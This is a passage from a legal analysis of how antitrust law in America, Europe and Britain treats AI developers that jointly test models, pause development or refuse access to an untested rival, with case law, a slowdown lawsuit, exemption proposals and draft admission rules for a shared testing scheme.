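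The main exception is *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985). Aspen Skiing owned three of the four ski areas at Aspen, Colorado, and Highlands owned the fourth. For years they had jointly sold a ticket that covered all four. Aspen Skiing then offered to continue only if Highlands accepted a much smaller share of the revenue than usual. Highlands refused, and the ticket ended. When Highlands tried to put together its own package, Aspen Skiing would not sell it lift tickets even at the full public price. Over four years, Highlands' share of the market fell from 20.5 to 11 per cent. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict for Highlands because Aspen Skiing had given up an arrangement that skiers liked, and sales it could have made, without any good business reason.

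In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court treated *Aspen* as a rare case, "at or near the outer boundary" of section 2. A New York law firm had complained that Verizon, the local telephone company, gave competing companies poor access to its network and so worsened the service the firm received. The Court rejected the claim. Justice Scalia wrote that companies would have less reason to build useful facilities if they had to share them, and that judges are badly placed to set the terms. Verizon had never chosen to sell this access, but provided it because a telecommunications law required it to.

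### Three ways to shut out an untested developer

Suppose a developer called Larch starts selling a model without having run the agreed safety tests.

Alder owns a testing site and decides on its own that its competitor Larch cannot use it. Section 1 does not apply, because Alder has not agreed with anybody. Section 2 could apply only if Alder had monopoly power or was close to it, and even then, Larch would find it very hard to win after *Trinko*. Alder is most at risk if it once dealt profitably with Larch and then stopped, as Aspen Skiing did. It can reduce this risk by announcing the testing condition before it admits its first customer and by applying the condition to its own models.

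If Alder owns the site with two other developers and they exclude Larch, section 1 applies. If Larch can hire another tester whose results hospitals and banks trust, it has lost a convenience, and a court would probably apply the rule of reason and find little harm. If customers will buy only models with the site's certificate, Larch has lost access to those customers, and the owners look more like the Associated Press. They would need to offer Larch the same tests as everyone else at a comparable price, and give it the certificate once it had met the condition.

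Suppose the owners also agree not to sell Larch computing power and to stop supplying any business that uses Larch's model. A hospital that wanted to keep Larch's model would have to give up the other three. The dress designers did nearly the same thing to shops, and withholding computing power could stop Larch's model as completely as withholding gas would have stopped Radiant's heater. A court would probably apply the per se rule, and the owners could not then present their evidence that the model was dangerous.

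Alder's decision to act alone is clearly the safest of these, and the agreement to cut off Larch's suppliers and customers is by far the riskiest. The joint site falls between them, but its risk could change a good deal depending on how important the certificate is and how fair the rules are.

Three cloud companies could each lawfully stop renting machines to Larch, as long as they decided separately. If their executives had spent the summer discussing common safety standards, though, Larch's lawyers would use those talks to argue that the three decisions were really one agreement. The companies would not necessarily lose, but they might spend years proving that they had not discussed Larch.

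In 2026 Anthropic decided that its Claude Mythos model was too good at finding security flaws to release publicly, and gave it to more than forty companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair their own systems. Madhavi Singh argues on the economics site ProMarket that this consortium, Project Glasswing, could be an illegal joint refusal to deal. Google could fix its browser before smaller competitors knew what was wrong with theirs, and the consortium included CrowdStrike but left out small security firms.

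The competitive disadvantage she describes could be real. But if Anthropic alone chose who got the model, the other companies were customers who accepted an offer, and it is hard to see what they jointly refused. Her claim would be much stronger if the members had asked Anthropic to keep their competitors out, or had agreed not to pass on what they learned. She also notes that the standard for being "critical" enough to join was unclear, which would look bad in court no matter who set it.

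### How the letter of 1824 would look in court

The Boston banks' letter of April 1824 would be strong evidence for an antitrust plaintiff. In it, two of the Suffolk's directors told their competitors how much circulation they could expect to gain by acting together, and seven banks joined the plan. Cartels are usually harder to prove because their members do not put their target in writing.

Motive alone does not determine whether an agreement is legal. Justice Brandeis explained in *Chicago Board of Trade v. United States* (1918) that judges look at intentions because they help to interpret the facts and predict the consequences. Here the letter is ambiguous. The banks wanted to take customers from competitors, which is ordinary competition, and they planned to do it by making other banks keep a promise printed on their notes. Lowell and Lawrence also wrote about the danger of bad notes,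 which was a real problem for the public.

The banks could have offered a good defence by pointing to the results. Par clearing made country notes a better product, and the country banks' circulation generally did not fall. A court would also ask whether seven banks had to act together to achieve this, which the banks would find harder to answer because the Suffolk was running the system alone within a few years.

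Two other agreements in Boston would have been harder to defend. The city banks' joint refusal of country notes in 1803 had no obvious benefit for anyone else. When the clearing house turned away the Bank of Mutual Redemption, it kept out a company that was about to compete with one of its members. The Associated Press lost its case over a similar rule.

For AI companies, internal messages matter as much as published letters. If an executive writes that a new test will "give us six months on Larch", the plaintiff will show that sentence to the jury at the start of the trial. An honest discussion of the danger would be better evidence for the defense, but it would not make an agreement lawful if it was illegal per se.

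### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for Northern California, alleging that the companies agreed to slow down the improvement of their models. The case rests on a single claim under section 1 (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). The plaintiffs want triple damages and an order to end the alleged agreement, and they hope to represent subscribers across the country.

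The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements by the companies' leaders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Within about an hour, Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI also agreed and, according to the plaintiffs, committed his company to the first step of Amodei's plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called it the right path. Two days later, Altman added that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

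The plaintiffs believe the cooperation started earlier. They cite a statement that senior employees of several developers signed in July about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the signers were asking governments to support a worldwide effort to slow automated AI development. The plaintiffs also cite the talks with Anthropic and Google that OpenAI confirmed in September.

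Asking permission has made things worse for the companies. Amodei wrote that the government should issue "a narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety, and Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs use Amodei's request as evidence that the companies knew their cooperation was legally risky, and Altman's reply as evidence that they went ahead anyway. This seems harsh on a company that openly raises a legal question, and it may make other executives less willing to raise one.

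Public statements can amount to an agreement. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, naming all eight in each letter, and asked them to make other cinemas charge at least 25 cents for certain films. Nobody proved that the distributors had discussed the request with each other. The Supreme Court still found a conspiracy, because each distributor knew the others had received the same proposal and each had largely gone along with it.

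The distributors, however, had put the new prices into their contracts. An executive who says a competitor is right about AI has not promised to do anything, and may agree with an essay while planning to release the next model as soon as it is ready. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the plaintiffs need facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, not just similar behaviour. Altman's alleged commitment to a specific step and the weeks of meetings help them more than Musk's three words.

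The plaintiffs also have to show that subscribers lost something. Prices did not rise, so they argue that subscribers pay the same for a product that is improving more slowly than it would have under competition. Suppose ten million people pay $20 a month, and the slowdown makes the service worth 5 per cent less than it should have been. Each loses $1 a month, which comes to $120 million a year, or $360 million when tripled. A court can make any one of the defendants pay the whole amount. But the 5 per cent in this example is invented, and it is hard to measure how good a model would have been if its developer had hurried. Levine notes that the plaintiffs acknowledge that no effect had yet appeared in the products when they sued.

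The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies are lying about the danger, and given the engineers' case, they don't need to. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to all the companies asking Congress for regulation. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between the most powerful companies control its safety. Both sides claim to be protecting the public, but they disagree about whether competitors should do it by agreement.

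Karpf (2026) asks a similar question outside court in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He accepts that competition for money can make AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow. If everyone slows down, the leader is more likely to stay ahead. The Boston banks could at least say their plan made them compete for business they did not have.

None of the four companies immediately responded to the Associated Press's request for comment. Their formal answers were due in court on 14 and 15 October, and a magistrate judge scheduled the first case management conference for 23 December. By early December, there seems to have been no news of a ruling, a settlement or a decision on whether the plaintiffs can represent other subscribers.

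On 30 November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had delayed some of its training. If Anthropic decided this alone, the delay was lawful, but the plaintiffs could still present it as the first sign that the company was keeping its side of a bargain.

### An agreed pause and a required test

Developers who want to pause together have a serious argument. Felstead quotes Anthropic's view that one company stopping alone "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society time to catch up. A 2023 open letter asked every developer to stop training its most powerful models for six months. It attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no company stopped, and none could be confident that the others would.

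Developers who promise one another to stop training or releasing models have agreed to produce less, and courts ordinarily condemn such agreements under the per se rule. Felstead also notes that a pause will hold only if the companies make firm commitments, check on each other and punish anyone who cheats, but those same features prove they have an agreement. A vague understanding would be harder to prosecute, but it probably wouldn't work.

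A testing condition leaves each developer free to train as fast as it likes. A developer can improve its model every week, sell it to anyone and still use the facility, provided it has tested the version it is selling. It can also skip the tests and do without the facility. Because the owners have agreed on what the facility requires, and not on how many models to build or when to release them, there is a reasonable chance that a court would judge their agreement under the rule of reason.

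Amodei's later proposals for legislation also show the distinction. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the five principles in Amodei's second essay. Three are risk assessment, testing by outsiders, and evaluators with employee-like access. A facility could require any of these without dictating how fast a developer works. The other two are a speed limit on AI that improves itself and a slower pace at the frontier. If competitors adopted those by private agreement, it would be much harder to call them conditions of access.

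But a test can easily become a way for competitors to set the pace of development. Felstead discusses a scheme, proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities. Other developers hear about the failure and stop work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. One company's failed test therefore reduces its competitors' output. Felstead thinks separate contracts between each developer and an independent auditor would be more defensible, though they would still work much like an agreement between competitors.

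Even an ordinary testing queue could have this effect. Suppose six developers agree to release nothing until a shared site has tested it, and the site can test two models a month. On average, each developer can then release only one model every three months, however quickly it works. The owners have slowed releases by deciding how many testers to hire. Even if they never discussed or intended a slowdown, a court would ask why they hadn't hired more.

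The owners could avoid much of this trouble by accepting results from any qualified outside tester, so that the site's capacity did not limit the industry. They could also promise a result within a fixed time and let a developer keep its access if the site missed the deadline. Testers would need to keep each developer's bookings secret from its competitors. If competitors learned that a developer had booked a test in March for a large new model, they would know roughly when to expect it and might feel less need to hurry with their own.

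## Legal permission for a joint refusal in America and Europe

The owners of a shared facility can seek legal protection before they turn anyone away. In America they could ask for the Justice Department's opinion, register under a statute that encourages cooperation, or submit to close government supervision. Some companies have also asked for an exemption. As of December 2026, no route open to a facility would fully protect a joint refusal, and none would bind the authorities in Europe, where the rules differ.

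### A letter from the Justice Department

A company unsure about a plan can describe it to the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and ask for a business review letter, in which the Division states whether it expects to challenge the plan. The Division stopped giving these letters in 2021. It invited requests again in July 2026, according to *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

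The owners would have to apply before the facility refused anyone, because the Division considers only proposed conduct. They would submit the facility's rules, describe their competitors and markets, and supply anything else the Division asked for. The request and the reply normally become public, though the owners could ask the Division to keep test questions confidential. They might be reluctant to hand over an internal memo about which developers were likely to fail.

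If the Division has no objection, it replies that it has "no present intention" to sue. It gave this answer in January 2013 about a joint venture between a fuel company and an aviation company, even though the venture would be the only provider of flight support services at an airport in Connecticut. Replies generally took three to six months, but Morrison Foerster warns that they may now take longer because the Division is short of staff.

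A favourable letter would remove the threat of a federal lawsuit, at least for a while. It would not bind a court or stop an excluded developer, such as the invented Larch, from suing for triple damages. The Division can also reverse its position, as it did on the patent rules of the IEEE, a standards body for engineers. It wrote approvingly about the rules in 2015, then withdrew much of its support in a 2020 letter, under new leadership.

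Just Security considers the procedure too slow for urgent collaboration, and it would certainly not help two engineers who need to discuss a jailbreak the same day. But an access rule can wait six months, so a facility that planned to open next year would lose little by asking. American enforcers also seem willing to listen. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports a senior American official's view that enforcers need to hear more about safety collaborations before deciding whether there is a problem.

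### Registering a joint venture or a standards body

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984 to reassure companies that wanted to do research together, and extended it to joint production in 1993. Under the expanded law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge a qualifying venture by the rule of reason. The partners can also avoid triple damages if, within 90 days of signing a written agreement, they tell the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) who they are and what they plan to do. The government then publishes a notice, and a plaintiff who later wins a case about the notified activity collects only its actual losses, with interest and legal costs.

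If Larch proved that an unlawful exclusion had cost it $100 million, the owners would normally owe $300 million. A notification would reduce that to $100 million plus interest. The limit also applies to claims under state antitrust law.

Felstead (2026) argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that well-drafted safety projects could qualify for the statute's protection, since it covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. The statute excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not protect a joint pause. It probably would protect a testing site, and it lets partners run a venture on a proprietary basis, which ought to cover a reasonable rule about who can use the site. An agreement to stop selling computing power to Larch would concern business outside the venture, so the notification would not protect it.

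Just Security objects that researchers working quickly often have no formal contract to report to the authorities. That is an obstacle to sharing warnings, but a facility with several owners would need a written agreement anyway.

In 2004 Congress extended the same benefits to organisations that develop voluntary standards, including their work checking whether products meet a standard, which is close to what a testing body would do. To qualify, an organisation needs open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and decisions by consensus. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been planning could be designed to meet these requirements.

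But the extension protects only the organisation. A company that takes part in the work and stands to gain from it remains fully liable. If the Authority's members rigged a test against Larch, Larch could collect its actual losses from the Authority and triple damages from the members. This seems fair, since in the plastic pipe dispute it was the steel producers who packed the meeting.

The standard also has to be voluntary, and developers would find it harder to call it voluntary if they enforced it by jointly refusing to deal with anyone who ignored it.

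### Supervision by a state or a federal agency

Competitors can sometimes escape the Sherman Act if a government is really making the decision. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court allowed California to keep raisins off the market to raise their price, because Congress had not meant the Act to restrain states. Private parties can share this immunity if they carry out a clear state policy and the state actively supervises them.

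North Carolina's dental board claimed state-action immunity from antitrust law without being supervised by the state. Six of its eight members were practising dentists. When dentists complained that other businesses were whitening teeth for less, the board sent at least 47 letters telling them and their suppliers to stop. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a board controlled by people active in the market it regulates needs real state supervision to be immune, even if state law calls it a public agency. The supervisor cannot be active in that market, and must review the substance of the board's decisions and have the power to overturn them.

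A state legislature would have to adopt a policy of keeping untested developers out of an AI facility. A state official would then have to examine the owners' grounds for refusing Larch and have the power to order them to admit it. A statute that set the access rule but left the owners to apply it would not be enough.

Federal regulation can also displace antitrust law. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), investors accused ten investment banks of working together to charge excessive commissions on newly issued shares and of making customers promise to buy more shares later at higher prices. The Supreme Court threw the case out because the Securities and Exchange Commission had the power to regulate this conduct and was using it, the conduct was central to the market the Commission supervised, and antitrust courts might have punished things the Commission allowed. The Court ruled this way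 even though the Commission disapproved of much of the alleged conduct.

AI developers have no regulator like that. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models, but it does not appear to have the power to decide whom a private facility must admit. If Congress gave an agency that power and the agency used it, the facility's owners might have a good defence against private plaintiffs as well as the government, but they would no longer have the final say over whom to admit.

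### The bill before Congress

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the most detailed exemption in July 2026, and two representatives introduced it in the House. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect companies that share information and assistance, including staff and computer hardware, related to certain serious risks. It would also protect agreements between companies to delay or limit the release, use, training or testing of AI to reduce those risks.

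The bill covers help with chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, and AI that people can no longer oversee or switch off. It also covers theft by countries such as China, and AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers. Most safety tests a facility might require would fall within this list.

Companies that only shared information would not have to file anything. Companies planning a joint delay or limit would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the restriction. They would not need its approval, and the notice would stay secret. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of their conduct had any other purpose.

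The bill does not make clear whether developers could exclude a rival. Its protection for sharing information expressly excludes boycotts, but its protection for delays and limits has no such exception and is not confined to limits on the companies' own models. The owners of a scheme for recognising AI agents could therefore argue that refusing Larch's untested agents is a limit on the "use" of AI. The sponsors seem not to have intended this, since a one-page summary from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), lists boycotts among the things that would stay illegal. Courts usually read antitrust exemptions narrowly, so it would be rash to rely on this gap when building a facility.

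The owners would also have trouble with the question of purpose. When Larch loses customers, its competitors gain some, and Larch's lawyers would argue that this gain was a substantial part of the plan.

The Justice Department could also stop a well-intentioned refusal if it showed that the refusal would probably increase the overall risk. This gives a facility another reason to share its warnings with everyone and withhold only commercial benefits.

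Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. By early December there seems to have been no news that Congress had enacted either version. Schiff and Banks modelled their bill on a 2015 law that lets companies share warnings about cyberattacks, which is not an entirely encouraging precedent. The news site ArcaMax reports that political objections to the government's cybersecurity agency have helped to delay a long-term renewal of that law.

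### Guidelines withdrawn and not replaced

Until December 2024 companies could at least consult the guidelines on collaboration that the Justice Department and the FTC had issued in 2000. They explained how the agencies analysed joint projects and included a safety zone for collaborators whose combined market share was no more than 20 per cent. The largest AI developers would probably have exceeded that limit. A second safety zone, for joint research that left at least three comparable independent efforts, might have been more useful to them.

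The agencies withdrew the guidelines because they no longer reflected current court decisions or technologies such as AI, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, dissented from the withdrawal and later complained that it had "left millions of businesses in the dark". On 23 February 2026 the agencies opened a joint inquiry into replacing the guidelines. They asked for views on information sharing and conditional dealing, among other subjects, so new guidelines could well address access rules.

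The agencies were still revising the guidelines on 1 July, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) notes. No new version seems to have appeared by early December.

A 2014 policy statement on sharing cybersecurity information is still in force. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, argues in its comments to the inquiry that the statement suits technical details like internet addresses better than jailbreaks or tampered training data. Neither document could stop a private lawsuit.

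### The dispute over an exemption

The best argument for an exemption concerns steps that no company wants to take first. Just Security, whose contributors helped to develop the bill, gives the example of letting the government examine a new model for longer than the 30 days requested in a recent executive order. A company that allowed 90 days might lose two months of sales to a competitor that allowed 30. If both agreed on 90, neither would lose those sales to the other, but a court might treat the agreement as an illegal limit on output.

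Felstead also argues that a company's lawyers may stop safety projects even if most would survive in court, because the possible penalty is large and the benefit goes mainly to the public. He wants Congress to protect agreements to limit output if they respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and are subject to review. He would also accept new guidance from the agencies or an exemption for sharing information. His list of collaborations to protect includes joint testing, pooled computing power and pauses, but not the exclusion of a rival.

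The Competitive Enterprise Institute wants the agencies to create safe harbours for AI safety and cybersecurity, partly to reduce the need for regulation. It quotes Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, who would not extend them to "exclusionary access rules lacking technical or investment-based justification". A requirement to test a model before using an agent scheme has a technical justification, so the safe harbours might cover some exclusions.

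Ferguson has become one of the most prominent critics of an exemption, although he wanted the old guidelines kept. Three days after Amodei published his essay on slowing down, Ferguson said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption are asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He was speaking for himself, Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The administration seems to agree with him, judging by Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

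Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. Their suspicion is reasonable. Developers have shared jailbreaks since 2025 without an exemption, so a broad one would mainly add permission for agreements that courts usually condemn. But "ruse" implies that the executives do not believe in the danger they describe. That is hard to know, and it matters little because an exemption could help a company shut out competitors even if its executives were sincere.

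Most of the antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November also opposed an exemption, but wanted guidance or prompt business review letters. One pointed out that agencies can amend or withdraw bad guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a bad law. Another thought a standards body could deal with the problem under existing law, and a third preferred government regulation. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller agrees that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the argument about a waiver suggests.

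| Proposal | Sharing warnings | Agreeing to pause | Refusing an untested rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felstead's changes to the law | Covered | Covered for a limited time, with review | Not mentioned |
| Competitive Enterprise Institute's safe harbours | Covered | Probably not covered | Perhaps covered, if the rule has a technical justification |
| Schiff and Banks's bill | Covered | Covered after notice to the Justice Department | Unclear |
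| Guidance or a review letter | Probably favourable | Doubtful | Depends on the facility's rules |

The critics have the better case on exclusion. Developers who refuse a rival access to a shared facility gain from the refusal and also decide whether it was justified, while sharing a warning puts nobody out of business. If an exemption took away the rival's right to sue, someone independent would need to hear its complaint.

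### Article 101 and standards in Europe

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies, and decisions by their associations, that restrict competition. An agreement can still be lawful if it meets four conditions. It must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress, and consumers must get a fair share of the benefit. It must restrict competition no more than those benefits require, and it must not allow the companies to eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

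The companies judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions and must prove that they do if challenged. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover for the previous year. For a developer that took in $17 billion every quarter, the maximum would be $6.8 billion, though most fines are far below the limit.

Benefits to the public can count for more in Europe than they did in the American engineers' case. In a decision published in 2000, the Commission allowed washing-machine makers with more than 90 per cent of European sales to agree to stop making and importing the least efficient machines. Customers would pay more for a machine but save on electricity. The Commission also counted the reduction in pollution and estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of the machines.

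Developers could make a similar argument for keeping untested models out of an agent scheme, but they would have trouble quantifying the benefits. Engineers can measure a washing machine's electricity use, but nobody can say with much confidence how many biological attacks a safety test prevents. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, the people who benefit from an agreement should also overlap substantially with the customers it harms. That overlap may be easier to show for AI because so many people use it.

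A European court has already ruled on a joint refusal much like the one considered here. SCK, a Dutch foundation, certified crane-hire companies, which promised not to hire extra cranes from uncertified ones. The Commission condemned this promise, and the court upheld its decision in *SCK and FNK v Commission* (1997). The Commission indicated that such a scheme might have been acceptable if it had been completely open, independent and transparent, and had accepted equivalent guarantees from other schemes. An AI facility would therefore face less legal risk in Europe, as in America, if it accepted outside testers' results.

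The 2023 guidelines explain when companies can set standards together without restricting competition. Anyone in the market should be able to help write the standard, and the procedure should be transparent. Companies should be free to ignore the standard, and those that want to use it should have access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

A facility could easily meet most of this description, but the requirement that companies be free to ignore the standard is harder to satisfy. Larch could skip the tests only by giving up whatever the facility provides. That probably does not matter if the facility provides something minor, but if Larch can hardly sell in Europe without it, the Commission would have to examine the effects on competition. Under the guidelines, it is much more serious for manufacturers to set a standard and press others not to sell products that fail it. A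 promise to cut off any hospital that used Larch's model would probably fall into this category.

UEFA runs Europe's main club football competitions and also claimed the power to approve new ones. In *European Superleague Company* (2023), the European Court of Justice held that a body in this position can use such a power only under transparent, objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate criteria. Developers who sell models and also decide whether a competitor has passed a safety test have the same conflict of interest.

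The Commission can send companies a letter of informal guidance on a new question, but the letter would not bind the courts. The Commission may also be hard to persuade. Law360 reports that Europe's chief antitrust enforcer believes competition in AI reduces risk.

### When a dominant company refuses access in Europe

Article 102 prohibits a company from abusing a dominant position, and it can apply to a single owner or to several that are dominant together. A company with less than 40 per cent of a market is unlikely to be dominant, so the article poses little risk to most testing services in 2026. An agent scheme that nearly every large shop in Europe relied on would face a greater risk.

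For a long time the leading case on refusing access gave dominant companies a good deal of freedom. Oscar Bronner, who published a small Austrian newspaper with 3.6 per cent of national circulation, wanted to use the home-delivery network of Mediaprint, whose papers had nearly half. The European Court of Justice decided in *Bronner* (1998) that Mediaprint could refuse unless the network was indispensable and the refusal would probably eliminate all competition from Bronner and had no objective justification. Bronner could use the post or sell his paper in shops and kiosks, and the network was not indispensable just because his paper was too small to pay for its own.

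The Court took a stricter view of Google in February 2025. The energy company Enel had an app for finding and booking electric car chargers, and wanted it to work on Android Auto, Google's system for running phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, partly because it had no template for such apps. Italy's competition authority fined Google just over €100 million.

The Court ruled that *Bronner* does not apply when a dominant company has built a platform for others to use as well as itself. Refusing access to such a platform can be an abuse even if a competitor could survive without it. The company may refuse if an app would threaten the platform's security or integrity, or if making the app work is technically impossible. Otherwise, it may have to build a template for the app within a reasonable time, and it can charge for the work.

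A shared AI facility is also a service for others, so a dominant one would probably have to justify its refusals under the Android Auto judgment. If its testing site became dominant, Alder, the invented company that was the site's sole owner, would therefore have less freedom to refuse in Europe than *Trinko* gives it in America. An agent scheme could argue that an untested agent might defraud the shops in the scheme and so threaten the scheme itself. A testing site could hardly refuse Larch's model for being untested, since the site exists to test models.

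### Britain

Britain's Competition Act 1998 contains very similar prohibitions and much the same four conditions. The Android Auto decision may influence British courts, but they do not have to follow European judgments made after 2020.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority treats agreements on climate change more leniently than others, but it does not seem to do the same for AI safety. Since 2023 it has been willing to count a climate agreement's benefits to everyone in the country, not just to the customers who pay for it. It has also promised not to fine companies that discuss such an agreement with it beforehand and hear no objection.

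British ministers can also exempt an agreement by order, without a new act of Parliament, if there are "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". They did this in 2020 so that supermarkets could coordinate supplies during the pandemic. An order could in principle cover a joint refusal, which makes this the quickest complete protection in any of the three jurisdictions. But ministers would find it much harder to justify letting three developers shut out a fourth than letting supermarkets share delivery lorries.

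### Lawful in one country and not in another

Permission in one country is rarely a defence in another. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), plaintiffs accused London reinsurers of agreeing not to cover certain American risks. The reinsurers replied that British law allowed the agreement. The US Supreme Court let the case go ahead because the agreement was meant to affect the United States and did. British law allowed the agreement but did not require it, so the reinsurers could have obeyed both countries' laws by not making it.

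The European Court of Justice had used the same reasoning against American companies five years earlier, in *Wood Pulp* (1988). American wood pulp exporters pointed out that an American statute exempted export cartels. The court answered that the statute allowed such cartels but did not require them, so American companies selling in Europe still had to follow European law.

If Congress passed Schiff and Banks's bill, the owners of a facility could therefore win an antitrust case in California and still lose one in Brussels. If they refused access to a French developer that had not run the agreed tests, the refusal would affect competition in Europe, and a confidential American notice would not help them there. The secrecy might even hurt them, since European authorities look for transparent rules.

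It would be simpler for the owners to follow the strictest rules everywhere than to run the facility differently in each place, because a model usually goes on sale in many countries at once, and an agent scheme is more useful if a shop in Lyon and a shop in Boston recognise the same agents. The owners would then have to publish the condition, apply it to themselves, accept other testers' results, and give a refused developer reasons and a way to regain access.

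### Developers in China

A facility owned by American companies would have little influence over a developer in China that sold mainly to Chinese customers, because the developer could ignore the tests and keep its market. If a developer in China had customers abroad and the facility refused it access, it could complain to European authorities. It could also complain to Chinese authorities, because Chinese competition law covers foreign conduct that affects the Chinese market.

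Testing could then reduce American developers' lead. According to Just Security, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum has testified that American models used to be 12 to 18 months ahead of foreign ones and are now only 4 to 6 months ahead. The hypothetical developer at the start of this comparison spent ten weeks testing its model and fixing a fault. If nobody in China did the same, that delay would equal between two fifths and three fifths of the current lead. This is the worst case, since some testing can overlap with other work. If every later model takes equally long to test, the delay shrinks the lead only once.

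An agreement between governments might cover Chinese developers, but Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States must be ready to threaten restrictions to get a mutual agreement. An association of companies cannot make that threat.

The facility would still have some influence over Chinese models sold abroad. Many of the best are open-weight, so an American company can download one and use it to run a shopping agent. The operators of a recognition scheme could ask that company for the test results, whoever built the model. The facility could also download the model and test it without the developer's permission, much as the Suffolk could buy a bank's notes without asking the bank. It could then publish the results for customers, though it could not make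 the developer fix a fault.

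## Admission rules, appeals and government supervision

The operator of a shared facility has to apply its testing condition to companies that compete with the owners. Suppose three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, jointly own a scheme through which online shops recognise AI agents, and open it to other developers. The rules below, with invented deadlines and amounts, are one way they could run it.

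### The rules and the reasons for them

A committee of outside scientists writes the tests. Developers' staff can advise the committee and comment on drafts, but they have no vote. This is to prevent a repeat of what steel producers did when they packed a meeting to keep plastic pipes out of a safety code. Shutting the companies out would be a mistake, since only they have much of the knowledge needed to write a good test. Thomas would have them lend research and safety staff to the committees that write audit rules. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests making certifiers' staff sell their shares in developers, limiting how many staff come from the industry, and keeping recent industry employees off the board. The committee publishes a description of each test, but not its questions, 90 days before the test takes effect.

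Any qualified tester can run the tests, so a queue at one site can't delay everyone's releases. The scheme borrows its conditions for testers from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which bans financial interests between an auditor and a developer, and payment that depends on the result. Developers might still shop around for a lenient tester, so the scheme's staff repeat one test in ten, chosen at random, and stop accepting work from a tester whose results they can't reproduce.

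The developer has to file a short statement, signed by the tester, that names the model version, the tests, the dates and the number of runs. The developer doesn't need a good score, because the tests are not yet reliable enough to justify denying anyone access over a bad one. The tester publishes its conclusions, leaving out anything dangerous.

If no statement arrives, the scheme's compliance officer writes to the developer, explains what is missing and allows 30 days to file it, book a test or object. The New York Stock Exchange lost the Silver case because it had not given notice, an explanation or a chance to object. The Suffolk sent warnings first, but weakened them by not enforcing its ban on overdrafts. To avoid the same problem, the compliance officer can extend the deadline only if a tester caused the delay.

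After the deadline, the scheme cuts the spending limit for agents running on the untested model from $500 a purchase to $50, and a month later to $0. Agents running on the developer's older, tested models keep the full limit. The developer still receives warnings about jailbreaks and can still use the owners' testing site, since withholding either would endanger the public and put little pressure on the company. Shops can deal with the developer outside the scheme. If the owners told shops not to, they would be organizing a boycott, as the dress designers did against shops.

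A retired judge and two scientists hear each appeal. They are drawn by lot for each case from a list that the owners approve once a year. The limit stays unchanged while an appeal is pending. Thomas explains that a brokerage firm can appeal a FINRA decision within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission and finally to a federal court. A private scheme has no government agency between the panel and the courts, so a developer that loses before the panel has to sue.

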